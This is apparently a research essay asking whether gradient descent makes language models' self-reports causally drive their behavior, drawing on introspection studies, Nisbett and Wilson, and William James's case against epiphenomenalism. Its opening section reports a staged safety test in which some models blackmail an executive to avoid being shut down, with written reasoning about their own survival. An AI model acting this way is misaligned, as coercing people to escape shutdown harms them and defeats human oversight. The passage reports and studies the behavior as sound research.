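# Would gradient descent favor self-reports that actually drive a model's behavior?

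## What a self-report is, and what it means for one to drive behavior

A self-report is any output in which a language model describes its own states, reasoning, confidence or dispositions. Models often report how sure they are of an answer, the steps that led to it, or what they will do next. Most research on self-reports has examined whether they are true. Another question is whether they affect the model's behavior, for example whether a model that writes "I am not sure about this" then acts differently because it wrote those words.

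In the late nineteenth century, the psychologist William James argued that consciousness must have effects, because natural selection could not otherwise have shaped it. Gradient descent shapes language models, which raises a similar question about when training would make a model's self-reports affect its behavior.

In one staged scenario that researchers use to test models for dangerous behavior, the model handles a company's email. It reads that it will soon be shut down and finds evidence that Kyle, the executive responsible, is having an affair. Some models blackmail him, and the reasoning they write beforehand sometimes mentions their own survival. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested whether those sentences affected the decisions of four reasoning models. Researchers deleted the self-preservation sentences and had the model continue from the gap, repeating this until the idea stopped reappearing,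 which took about one to four rounds. Removing the stated motive barely changed the final decisions. The shift was about 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero for identical ones. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence. The test doesn't show whether something inside the models favored survival, because deleting a sentence does not delete the state that may have prompted it.

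### How a model comes to write about itself

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software cuts the input text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token, the network computes lists of numbers called activations, layer after layer. The activations depend on the text, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. The network uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling step picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Software then adds the new token to the text and runs the network again with the longer text as its input, or context.

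Because of this loop, an internal state can affect later behavior in two ways. Suppose some activation tracks how likely the model's current answer is to be right. Later positions can read that activation directly through attention, or the model can put it into words, which then come back as input. Only the second route passes through a self-report, and both are usually available at once. Attention in these models runs only backward, so experimenters can change one token without changing the activations at any earlier position.

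Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and a number called the loss measures how badly it does. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new text. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as dialogues that show how an assistant should respond to a user. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs, a reward scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result, such as whether a program passes its tests. Models trained this way usually write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text, before the final answer.

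Pretraining text is full of people describing their own minds, so imitation alone can produce fluent self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The last of the six steps in the account was reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. The simplest explanation is that the model was imitating how human writers describe their work.

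### Four causal relations

S is the internal state, R is the report, and B is the model's later behavior. Four relations can connect them, in any combination.

- S → R. The state produces the report. A report is grounded if it would change when someone changed the state it describes.
- R → B. The report produces later behavior. A report is causally effective if altering it, and nothing else, changes what the model does next. If altering it changes little or nothing, the report is decorative.
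- R ← S → B. One state produces both the report and the behavior. The two match, though neither causes the other, and S is their common cause.
- R → reader → B. A person reads "I am unsure" and asks for a second attempt, or a monitoring program flags the sentence and blocks an action. During training the reader may be a grader whose score alters the weights, and then the report affects later versions of the model.

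A self-report can matter a great deal because people respond to it, but that influence happens outside the model. The report may still play no causal role inside the model that wrote it.

A common cause of self-report and behavior is easier to suspect than to confirm. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) treats a shared cause as the mark of introspection, and proposes looking for computation that decision-making and self-report have in common, without reading the content of the report. But the two do not always share much. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) used steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking disposition changed how models described themselves, beating the control in 31 of 40 test cells on one set of measurements, but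 did not reliably change the risks they took. Vectors built from the model's own choices changed its behavior but barely changed its self-description. Only vectors built from task instructions changed both. The experiment altered states and not the wording of reports, so it is evidence about the arrows out of S. It shows that what produces a model's talk about risk can differ from what produces its risky choices.

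### Accuracy, grounding and effect

A self-report can be accurate, grounded or effective, and people often confuse these three properties. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) gives the clearest example of a report that is accurate but not grounded. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the network design that nearly all language models share) because training taught it that sentence, not because it inspected its own architecture. A single report can have any of the eight combinations of these properties. The examples below are invented, except for the transformer sentence and the elephant poem.

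| Accurate | Grounded | Effective | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | A low-confidence state makes the model write "I am unsure of the date", and the sentence leads it to run a search. |
| yes | yes | no | The same sentence appears, but the low-confidence state would have triggered the search without it. |
| yes | no | yes | A memorized and true "I cannot open attachments" leads the model to ask for the text instead. |
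| yes | no | no | "I am a transformer-based language model", followed by the recipe the user wanted. |
| no | yes | yes | Stated confidence follows internal confidence but runs 20 points too high, and the model stops checking once the written number passes 90. |
| no | yes | no | The same inflated number stands on the last line, with nothing after it. |
| no | no | yes | "I have already run the tests" is false, and the model skips the tests because of it. |
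| no | no | no | The elephant poem, read aloud several times. |

If many reports stay accurate as the state they describe varies, they must depend on that state or on something that varies with it. Their accuracy is therefore some evidence that the state influences the reports, but no evidence that the reports influence behavior.

### A definition by intervention

To isolate the arrow from report to behavior, an experimenter has to set the report by hand. Judea Pearl's notation for causal inference writes this as do(R = r): the experimenter puts the text r in the report's place, whatever the model would have written there. Let s be the internal state just before the report and c the context up to that point. The effect of having r there rather than r′ is

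E(r, r′) = D[ P(B | do(R = r), s, c), P(B | do(R = r′), s, c) ]

where D is any sensible distance between two distributions of behavior, such as the difference in how often the model checks its work. The report is causally effective when E is large for two texts that describe different states, and decorative when E is close to zero for all of them. Because attention runs only backward, holding s fixed is easy in a language model: rewriting the report leaves every earlier activation intact. Activations after the report do change, and the experimenter lets them, since they are the means by which the words act.

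The same definition covers self-monitoring signals, the internal quantities that track a model's own processing, whether or not the model puts them into words. For these signals, the experimenter sets an activation instead of a sentence, either by steering it or by ablating (removing or blanking) a component to see what changes.

Observing reports and behavior together cannot replace the intervention. Suppose two models each write "unsure" exactly when an internal confidence signal is low. Model A checks its answer whenever the signal is low, while model B checks whenever the word "unsure" is in its context. Both models check after every "unsure" and never after "sure", so their logs are identical and no amount of logged data can distinguish them. If we replace "unsure" with "sure" on the low-confidence questions, model A still checks every time but model B never does, so E is 0 for model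 A and 1 for model B.

The same point holds when a report's influence on behavior is a matter of degree. Suppose behavior depends on both the state and the report, B = aS + bR, where b is the strength of the report's effect, and the report follows the state, R = gS. In observational data, B rises by a/g + b for each unit of R. Changing the state by one unit moves the report by g and the behavior by a + bg. Neither result gives b by itself, and a report with no effect on behavior (b = 0) can still correlate perfectly with it. Statistics could separate the two effects if reports also varied for reasons unrelated to S and someone could measure S completely, but no one has a complete measurement of S in a large model.

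A missing correlation is also weak evidence that self-reports don't drive behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' ratings of themselves with observers' ratings of their behavior. Human raters and an automated judge agreed fairly well on how guarded each model was (a correlation of .63), but the models' ratings of their own guardedness correlated −.14 with the observers' ratings. The self-ratings were inaccurate about how the models compared with one another, but each model might still follow its own stated caution once the statement was in its context.

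*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports the right kind of experiment. It cut an agent's reasoning at various points, inserted text proposing the agent's second-choice action, and forced a decision. Where the model had so far given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, the decision switched to the inserted action every time. Between 0.85 and 0.95 it switched in 90 percent of cases, and at 0.95 or more in 62.5 percent. Text can therefore drive action, but less so as the model becomes more committed. But the inserted text was about the action rather than the model's own state, so the figures do not apply directly to reports of confidence or motive. The model might also never have written that text itself, so some of the effect may come from its oddity. The resampling in the blackmail study avoids this problem because the model writes the replacement.

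Experiments that change a state and watch the report, such as those that plant a concept in a model's activations and ask about it, measure the grounding, g, but not b. They need to change the state itself, not just the surrounding text. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), a tool's description implied that using it would bring relief, and models reported feeling better. Changing only the context can't show whether the report changed while the state stayed the same, or whether the state changed and the report accurately reflected it. The second is possible because context can change a state, as when a sugar pill eases a patient's pain.

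### Three hard cases

In March 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum at around 92. Another looks up the last digit in a kind of memorized table, which includes facts such as that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That description is false, and probably ungrounded as well. The researchers attribute the mismatch to two separate learning processes, since the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations and learned to add through whatever circuits gradient descent built. A strict test of grounding would alter those circuits and check whether the explanation changes. The explanation came after the answer,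 so it cannot have influenced that answer, but it could influence the next sum because the carry method is now in the context. If a model writes out the carrying before it answers, it may actually compute the answer from those written digits, and the same description would then be true because the model followed it.

Suppose a model writes "I will be careful with the units" and then gets the units right. The promise may have worked by putting a reminder where later steps could read it. It is just as possible that the user's instructions made the model both promise and take care. To test this, we can replace the promise with a different sentence, keep everything before it, and count errors. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that the mere presence of a self-report in a session shifted a model's later behavior, even when it was a general personality questionnaire unrelated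 to the task. The trait scores predicted almost nothing about what each model did. Comparing the promise with a blank would therefore mix the effect of having any self-description in the context with the effect of this one. To isolate the effect of its content, we compare the promise, r, with a different self-report, r′.

An explanation given after an act cannot have caused that act, so it can only affect later behavior. If a model refuses a request and gives a made-up reason, it may well comply once the user removes that reason, in which case the made-up reason has affected what the model does. People also readily make up explanations for their behavior. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes the choice-blindness experiments, in which participants pick the more attractive of two faces and then justify their choice. On some trials the experimenter hands them the face they rejected,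 and they explain why it is the more attractive one.

### Nisbett and Wilson's observers

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic study of such explanations. In one demonstration, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied it when the interviewer asked. In another, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, with "Tide" as the target answer. Cues of this kind doubled the rate of target answers from 10 to 20 percent. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

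They also drew on a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. After he casually set one cord swinging, most solved the puzzle within 45 seconds by making a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirled on a cord, and all of them credited that hint instead.

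To find out where these mistaken explanations come from, Nisbett and his colleague Bellows gave women a file on an applicant for a counseling job and varied five facts in it, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. A second group, the observers, never saw the file. They answered general questions, such as how a person's good looks would affect how much they liked her.

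| Rating | Correlation of subjects' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of subjects' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The women correctly reported what had influenced their ratings of intelligence. The observers, who had no access to the women's thoughts, were also accurate, with a correlation of .98. On the other ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both had drawn on shared theories about what influences such judgments, and that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The same control can be applied to language models by having a second model read the same transcript in the observer's place.

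Researchers dispute how far the conclusion reaches. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, that some subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that their studies do not show that people could never report accurately. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that agreement with observers is confounded evidence, and indeed someone with real insight and someone with a good theory would give the same answer. It is harder to explain away cases where subjects and observers made the same mistake, though critics who reanalyzed the job-applicant data reported signs of access in them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared people's accounts of how they chose among options with computational models of their choices.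 Accuracy varied a good deal, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted, so people have access in some cases and not in others.

These findings concern the accuracy and source of reports, but an earlier part of the 1977 paper is more relevant to their effects. In one experiment it reviews, volunteers given only a flimsy reason to accept a second round of electric shocks learned faster and showed weaker skin responses than volunteers given a good reason, yet they did not report significantly less pain. In another, people who feared snakes went closer to a boa constrictor after hearing what they believed was their own calm heartbeat, but did not report less fear when asked. Because behavior changed without a matching change in the report, the report is unlikely to have caused the change in behavior. The researchers in those studies did not alter the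 reports themselves to see what effect that would have.

### Criteria for introspection

Much of the work on models' self-reports asks whether they amount to introspection. Comșa and Shanahan propose a deliberately lightweight definition: a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state through a causal process that links the state to the report. That is accuracy plus grounding. The elephant poem fails. Their positive example is temperature, the randomness setting, which the model cannot read directly. At a low setting Gemini 1.0 Pro looked back over its own responses, found them consistent and unadventurous, and correctly estimated that its temperature was low. (At a high setting the same prompt did not produce a correct answer.)

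Others think this is too easy, because anyone could have read the same responses. They also require privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates with hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people must go by your face or your words. The paper also cites a follow-up in which the model's temperature estimate tracked the style of the text rather than the actual setting.

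Lindsey sets four criteria. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The influence must be internal, which excludes a model that infers its state from its own earlier output. And the description must come from a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model has registered the fact about its state before or while reporting it. The last criterion addresses cases like one in which an experimenter stimulates whatever makes a model write "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and then write "love" without recognizing its own state until it has written the word. Lindsey grants that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this last criterion. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies all four criteria.

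The definition most closely tied to behavior comes from the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish. They define introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its ongoing behavior. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects that functional accounts of this kind include far too much. A network of thermostats monitors its own readings, adjusts the heating and sends updates to the owner's phone, but nobody thinks it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that a thermostat has no mental states to represent. Zakharova replies that the mechanism could be the same in a system that does have them, so the account has not explained what makes some self-monitoring introspective. Her objection has force against a theory of introspection, but it matters less for the question of what self-monitoring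 does. The thermostat is a clear example of self-monitoring that drives behavior, because falsifying its reading changes what the furnace does.

Even Kammerer and Frankish require only that the information be available for controlling behavior. As Zakharova notes, it can influence behavior but need not. The other definitions do not mention later behavior. Lindsey's four criteria all concern how a report is produced, so a model could meet all four and still behave exactly as it would have if it had reported the opposite.

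## The evolutionary argument that consciousness must have effects

In the 1870s several scientists and philosophers argued that human consciousness accompanies behavior but has no influence on it.

### Epiphenomenalism as James met it

Their view is now called epiphenomenalism. It holds that physical events in the brain cause conscious states, which themselves cause nothing. The view grew out of the study of reflexes. Descartes had described animals as self-sufficient nervous machines, but he credited the higher acts of humans to a rational soul. Nineteenth-century physiologists then found that the spinal cord, apparently without consciousness, could produce movements that looked intelligent. Some of them concluded that the cerebral hemispheres were the same kind of machine with more reflexes, which left no causal role for consciousness.

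James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), credits the philosopher Shadworth Hodgson with the decisive step of claiming that feelings have no effects. Around 1870 Hodgson compared feelings to the colors on the surface of a mosaic, whose stones stand for events in the nervous system. The stones hold each other in place without any help from the colors. The biologist Thomas Huxley supplied the most famous image in an 1874 address in Belfast, when he compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the engine.

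If this is true, James wrote, someone who knew Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings completely could explain every word and correction in the manuscript of *Hamlet* without mentioning a single thought. Feelings could not cause other feelings either. When good news seems to produce joy, one nerve process would be producing the next, each with its own feeling attached. James had begun an essay defending this view as a medical student in 1869, but he gave up when he realized he had no proof of it.

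The main reason for holding the view has changed little since then. If every bodily movement has a sufficient physical cause, a non-physical feeling has nothing left to contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) illustrates this with a brain event that causes both a feeling and the next brain event. The feeling then regularly precedes the behavior without causing it, just as a falling barometer precedes a storm. This is the common-cause pattern R ← S → B, with a feeling in place of the report. People who touch a hot stove pull their hand away before the pain starts, so withdrawal does not always require pain.

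### The general argument

James attacked epiphenomenalism in an 1879 essay, "Are We Automata?", and again in the *Principles*. Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, separates two objections in these texts. The general objection applies to consciousness of any kind:

1. Consciousness evolved by natural selection.
2. Natural selection favors a trait only if the trait affects survival or reproduction.
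3. If epiphenomenalism is true, consciousness affects neither.
4. So epiphenomenalism is false.

James suggested that consciousness makes a complex brain more reliable. Such a brain responds to very slight cues, which makes it adaptable but also unpredictable. He compared its responses to throws of dice, and thought consciousness loads the dice in favor of the animal's interests. He also observed that consciousness is most intense when we hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and fades when we act from habit. We would expect this if consciousness helped us decide. But an epiphenomenalist can answer that the brain works differently when we hesitate than when we act from habit, and that this difference makes consciousness more intense.

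### The argument from pleasure and pain

The other objection concerns a narrower fact. Eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant, while burns, suffocation and starvation are unpleasant. William Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, sets out the reasoning in steps, which in plainer words are:

1. For the most part, what benefits us feels good and what harms us feels bad.
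2. If pleasure and pain had no effects on behavior, nothing would explain this match.
3. If they do affect behavior, natural selection can explain it.
4. So the hypothesis that they have effects is better than the hypothesis that they have none.

According to step 3, an animal that put its head under water because it enjoyed suffocating would, in James's words, "enjoy a longevity of four or five minutes", while animals with better-matched feelings would survive and pass them on. But if feelings have no effects, burning could feel delightful and breathing agonizing, as long as the brain still made the body pull away from fire and keep breathing.

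This argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it needs a match that calls for explanation, but it doesn't need every evolved trait to be useful. James admitted exceptions such as drunkenness, which many people enjoy although it is harmful, but he thought the exceptions were never both vital and universal. Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, considers whether the match could be luck. She points out that pain might instead have gone with food and air, or with neutral things such as colors and background noise. Taken together, the possible mismatches are more probable than the actual arrangement. We also can't explain the match by saying that we could only have found ourselves in a world that has it, because creatures with mismatched feelings could live just as long and would be there to notice.

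Klein finds three features of life-essential pleasures and pains that suggest natural selection shaped them. These pleasures and pains form a pattern that is inheritable, systematically linked to harmful and beneficial states of the body, and universal among humans. He connects these features to two marks of adaptation that biologists still use.

One sign of adaptation is complexity. Biologists judged the pecten, an elaborate structure full of blood vessels in the bird's eye, to be an adaptation long before they could say what it did. For feelings to count as complex, Klein requires a variety of states whose relations to one another are stable across people and cultures. He draws on the writer Grant Allen, whose 1877 catalog of pains runs from chapped lips to amputation. Practically everyone finds a gallstone worse than chapped lips, and a broken limb worse than a pulled hair.

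The other mark is precision. When an insect lands on an Australian triggerplant, its weight releases a column that swings up and dabs it with pollen. This works only if the parts have the right sizes and weights. Klein sees comparable precision in feelings. Greater harm tends to hurt more, and particular needs have their own feelings, such as thirst when the body is dehydrated and a craving for salt when sodium runs low.

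### Could the feelings be a by-product?

Frank Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, gave what is now the standard reply. A polar bear's thick coat keeps it warm, which helps it survive in the Arctic, but the coat is also heavy and slows the bear down. Natural selection can still explain the heavy coat, because the weight comes with the warmth and the warmth helps the bear more than the weight harms it. Jackson concludes that we should expect an evolved trait only to help survival or to be a by-product of something that does. Feelings could be by-products of useful brain processes.

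That defeats the general argument, since consciousness could have evolved without selection favoring it for its own effects. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (Zack Robinson, Maley and Piccinini, 2015) develops this idea. A spandrel is the curved space between the arches under a dome, which forms whether or not the builders want it. Biologists use the word for by-products of evolution, such as the navel, which is left over from the umbilical cord. Consciousness could also be an accident that spread by chance, as eye color may have done.

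They propose three tests to keep "by-product" from becoming a label for anything we cannot explain. The harm done by a lasting by-product must not outweigh the good done by the trait it comes with. It should have either no obvious use or no plausible route by which selection could have produced it. We should also have some idea of what it is a by-product of. They think consciousness passes and is probably a by-product of the brain's complexity. It is doubtful that James's case passes the second test, because he thought pain had an obvious use. Their paper discusses consciousness in general, so it leaves the match between feelings and benefits largely unexplained.

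Klein replies that James knew about by-products and had good criteria for identifying them. James classed the fear of heights as one because it varies enormously between people and does more harm than good. Life-essential pains are more uniform and better organized, and Klein argues that accidental side effects would not be so complex and precise.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a by-product can also vary precisely with a useful trait. A thicker coat is both warmer and heavier, so the weight of a bear's coat follows its warmth quite precisely, even though the weight is a by-product. Similarly, if selection gave the brain a finely graded register of harm, a feeling produced by that register could be just as finely graded. But nothing in the register would explain why greater harm feels worse rather than better.

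William Robinson also has an explanation for why the match runs in the direction it does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He distinguishes sensory systems, which produce feelings such as tastes, from a reward system, which makes an animal repeat or avoid what it has just done. Selection can act on both, because both are neural and influence behavior, and it will favor animals in which they work well together. He proposes that "pleasure" refers to whatever conscious effect is produced by the part of the reward system that makes an animal repeat an action. The match then follows even if pleasure has no effects. A critic can still ask why that part of the brain produces a feeling that is good to have, since defining "pleasure" by its neural source does not explain this.

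### Do rival theories explain the match?

In *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*, Corabi (2014) disputes the claim that feelings' effects would explain why feelings match what helps or harms the body. His criticism covers both interactionism, the view that non-physical feelings act on the body, and physicalism, the view that feelings are themselves physical. Feelings have effects on both views, but neither view settles which effects, so pain might have made animals approach things instead of avoiding them.

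In a simplified case, harm feels either painful or pleasant, and one of two possible laws determines what feelings do.

| Law | What harm feels like | What the animal does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain repels, pleasure attracts | painful | avoids harm | survives, feelings match |
| Pain repels, pleasure attracts | pleasant | seeks harm | dies out |
| Pain attracts, pleasure repels | painful | seeks harm | dies out |
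| Pain attracts, pleasure repels | pleasant | avoids harm | survives, feelings inverted |

Under either law, selection leaves only animals that avoid harm. If we have no reason to expect one law over the other, the probability that the survivors' feelings match is ½. Under epiphenomenalism, selection also favors brains that avoid harm, and a one-way law attaches either pain or pleasure to the brain state responsible. If both attachments are equally likely, the probability of a match is again ½. Observing the match therefore favors neither theory.

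An interactionist can guarantee the match between pain and avoidance by adding that pain causes avoidance, but an epiphenomenalist can equally add that the brain states that cause avoidance also produce pain. Physicalists face a similar problem because, even if pain is identical to a brain state that causes avoidance, we had no grounds before investigating to expect that identity over its opposite.

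This is also the best way to understand William Robinson's charge that James's argument equivocates on "explanation". In an undemanding sense, we explain the match when we derive it from natural selection and some laws connecting brains with feelings. Epiphenomenalists can do this too. In a more demanding sense, we must also show why those laws hold rather than others, which the rival theories also fail to do. Epiphenomenalism looks worse than its rivals only if we hold it to the demanding standard and them to the undemanding one. Even so, Robinson calls the argument formidable, because epiphenomenalists must either offer their own explanation of the match or show that their rivals have none.

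Mørch accepts the criticism of the usual theories and proposes another. On her view, pain makes us try to avoid it because of how it feels, and no separate law is needed to connect the feeling to the avoidance. She imagines Maya, who has never been able to feel pain and does not know that it makes people avoid things. After a cure, Maya steps on a nail. Mørch argues that this one experience would be enough for Maya to predict that anyone who feels the same will try to avoid it, unless they have some other motive. On this view, nothing that feels like pain could attract us because of how it feels, which rules out the lower two rows of the table and raises the probability of a match from ½ to 1.

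A possible counterexample is pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report pain but are not bothered by it. Mørch replies that their pain lacks the unpleasant component of ordinary pain, and so does not feel the same. She also considers whether Maya's prediction could rest on an ingrained association. She answers that we can imagine other ingrained expectations being broken, such as the expectation that objects cannot act on each other at a distance, but we cannot imagine pain attracting us purely through its feel. Readers who can imagine this will not accept her answer. Her view may also conflict with physicalism, because physics does not seem to contain qualities whose effects one could predict from a single experience of them. The argument therefore supports the claim that pleasure and pain have effects, but only for someone who already finds it plausible that feelings have powers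 of their own.

### From feelings to reports of feelings

Reports of pain raise a special difficulty for epiphenomenalism, which implies that pain cannot cause someone to say "I am in terrible pain". Epiphenomenalists answer that the same brain event causes both the pain and the words, so the words still indicate the pain. Jackson compared this to two newspapers that each send a reporter to a football match. A result in one is good evidence that the other printed the same result, although neither copied the other.

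Jackson later changed his mind about what we can know this way. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he points out that we trust the comparison only because we have learned how newspapers get their results, which we learned through the effects newspapers have on us. Our knowledge of what pain is like also has a cause, which he now thinks is purely physical, so he gave up the argument that had led him to believe in non-physical feelings.

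Everyone in this dispute accepts that spoken words can have effects, as when a cry of pain brings help. The dispute is about whether the feeling behind the words has any effect. With language models, the doubt is about whether the self-reports themselves affect the model's behavior.

### The argument restated for training

A version for machine training replaces natural selection with gradient descent and feelings with self-reports:

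1. Training shapes a feature of a model only if the feature changes the loss.
2. Models' self-reports match their states or behavior in an organized way.
3. The best explanation is that training shaped the reports to match.
4. So the reports make a difference to what the model does.

The first premise is plausible only if "shapes" means that training favored the feature because of its own contribution to lowering the loss (or, in reinforcement learning, raising the reward). Each update changes many weights at once, so a change that helps with one thing can also alter another that has no effect on the loss, much as selection for a warmer coat can also make it heavier.

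Even then, the conclusion does not follow directly from the premise, because a report can change the loss without changing what the model does next. Evolution selected animals for how well they survived and reproduced, not directly for their feelings. Pretraining does score the words of a self-report, since they are part of the text the model has to predict. A model can lower its loss by writing "I am not sure" where a person would have written it, even if nothing later depends on the sentence. The conclusion follows only if training also rewards what the report leads to, and whether the gradient contains such a reward has to be calculated.

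Klein's standards for the match between reports and states carry over fairly well. A few accurate sentences are not enough, because a model can memorize a sentence like "I am a transformer." The reports should cover many kinds of states, and higher confidence should produce stronger statements of confidence. The match should also hold when the question is reworded and in models trained from different random starting weights, which would be the counterpart of universality among humans. Gemini guessed correctly about its temperature, while Claude gave a false account of how it does addition. An average over all self-reports would hide such differences, so it makes more sense to apply the argument to one kind of report at a time.

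The third premise faces the strongest alternative explanations. A model's reports could match its behavior because it imitates people, whose reports match their behavior to some extent. The model could also have learned a general theory of how such systems behave, like the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's study, or one internal state could produce both the report and the behavior. In all these cases, the match would be a by-product of learning something else.

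James's evidence suggests one way to separate the explanations. He found the match between feelings and benefits strongest for vital functions, and weaker for drink, where less depended on it. If training shaped reports for their effects, the match should likewise be best where a task's result depends on the report's content. Unlike evolutionary biologists, experimenters can also repeat the history with one thing changed. They could train two copies of a model on the same data and, in one of them, prevent later positions from attending to the self-report. If the match is equally good in both, the report's effects on the model cannot have produced it.

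Corabi's objection applies here too. Imagine that a model gets reward only for correct answers, and that its written reports help it decide when to check its work. It could write "unsure" when its confidence is low and check whenever it reads "unsure", or it could use the word "sure" in exactly the same way. Both codes lead to the same answers and the same reward, so the usefulness of the report does not explain why its words are true. Something else has to favor the honest code, and pretraining is the obvious candidate, because in human writing "I am not sure" tends to come before checking. In that case, imitation partly explains why the reports match the model's confidence, and the reward only preserved a code that was already there.

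If training shaped self-reports for their effects, the reports had effects during training, but they may no longer have them. Later training could have given the model another way to produce the same behavior, leaving the reports without a function. The reports' effects might also have come through a reader, such as a grader who preferred answers with honest-sounding statements of doubt. To show that a report affects the model now, researchers still need to intervene on the report itself.

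The conclusion could be true even if the third premise is false. Robinson and colleagues stress that a by-product can still have effects. The pinkish-gray color of the brain's cortex reflects light, though nothing selected it for that. Similarly, a model might learn from human text both to write "I should double-check this" and to double-check after reading it. The sentence would then affect the model's behavior, even though no reward had ever favored it for that effect.

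### Where the comparison breaks down

An epiphenomenal feeling has no effects by definition, so a feeling that altered even one nerve cell would not be epiphenomenal. A decorative self-report, by contrast, is ordinary text that later positions can attend to, and it is decorative only because of the model's current weights.

This makes the machine question much easier to test, because we can replace a sentence in a model's context and measure whether its behavior changes. Nobody can remove a pain while leaving the brain exactly as it was, and if epiphenomenalism is true, removing the pain would make no measurable difference. We can run the experiment on a model without deciding whether it has experiences, and the result could differ between models, tasks and stages of training. For example, if correct answers came to depend on whether the model had written "unsure", gradient descent could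 teach it to use the word, but further evolution could not give an epiphenomenal feeling any effect.

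## What gradient descent rewards in a self-report

Training can select a self-report for its effects only if some reports lead to more reward than others. Reinforcement learning turns rewards into weight changes using a formula called the policy gradient, which lets us work out when a report's content makes a difference.

### The two parts of the gradient

Suppose a model in internal state s writes a report r, takes an action a, such as giving an answer, and receives a reward R. It writes r with probability π(r | s) and takes the action with probability π(a | s, r). Here r covers everything the model might write at that point, including nothing at all. Training tries to raise the average reward, J, and the gradient of J has two terms:

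∇J = mean[ R ∇log π(r | s) ] + mean[ R ∇log π(a | s, r) ]

The first term changes which report the model writes, and the second changes what the model does once the report is there. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits the gradient the same way, with one term for the reasoning text and one for the final answer. In the standard method, as *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes it, every token of an attempt is weighted by the same reward for the final result, usually minus the average reward of several attempts at the same question.

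Let Q(s, r) be the average reward that follows when the model writes r in state s. For a given state, the first term equals

Σ_r Q(s, r) ∇π(r | s)

If Q has the same value for every report, we can take it outside the sum, leaving Q times the gradient of Σ_r π(r | s). That gradient is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Making one report likelier makes others less likely, and when all of them lead to the same reward, the effects on expected reward cancel. So reward does not select among reports, regardless of their accuracy.

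With only two possible reports, the push toward r is π(1 − π)[Q(s, r) − Q(s, r′)], where π is the probability of r. Given the state s, only random sampling decides which report appears, so the difference in brackets is the report's causal effect on the reward. The model may both say "I am sure" and answer correctly more often on easy questions, but this correlation adds nothing to the gradient. If the report has no effect, the answer to any one question is as likely to be right after "I am sure" as after "I am not sure".

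If a decorative report has no effect on the answer, its update is zero only on average over many attempts. In a single batch, "I am sure" may happen to accompany more right answers, and the update then makes the phrase more likely. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) criticizes standard methods for giving filler words updates as strong as those for valid reasoning steps. For words with no effect, these updates have no consistent direction, but they can still change the wording of a report a good deal during training without any selection for what it says.

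Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, calculate the size of the push for reasoning in general. Let α be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, β the chance after incorrect reasoning, and c the current share of correct reasoning. The average advantage of correct reasoning, meaning its reward relative to other attempts in units of the standard deviation σ, is

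(1 − c)(α − β) / σ

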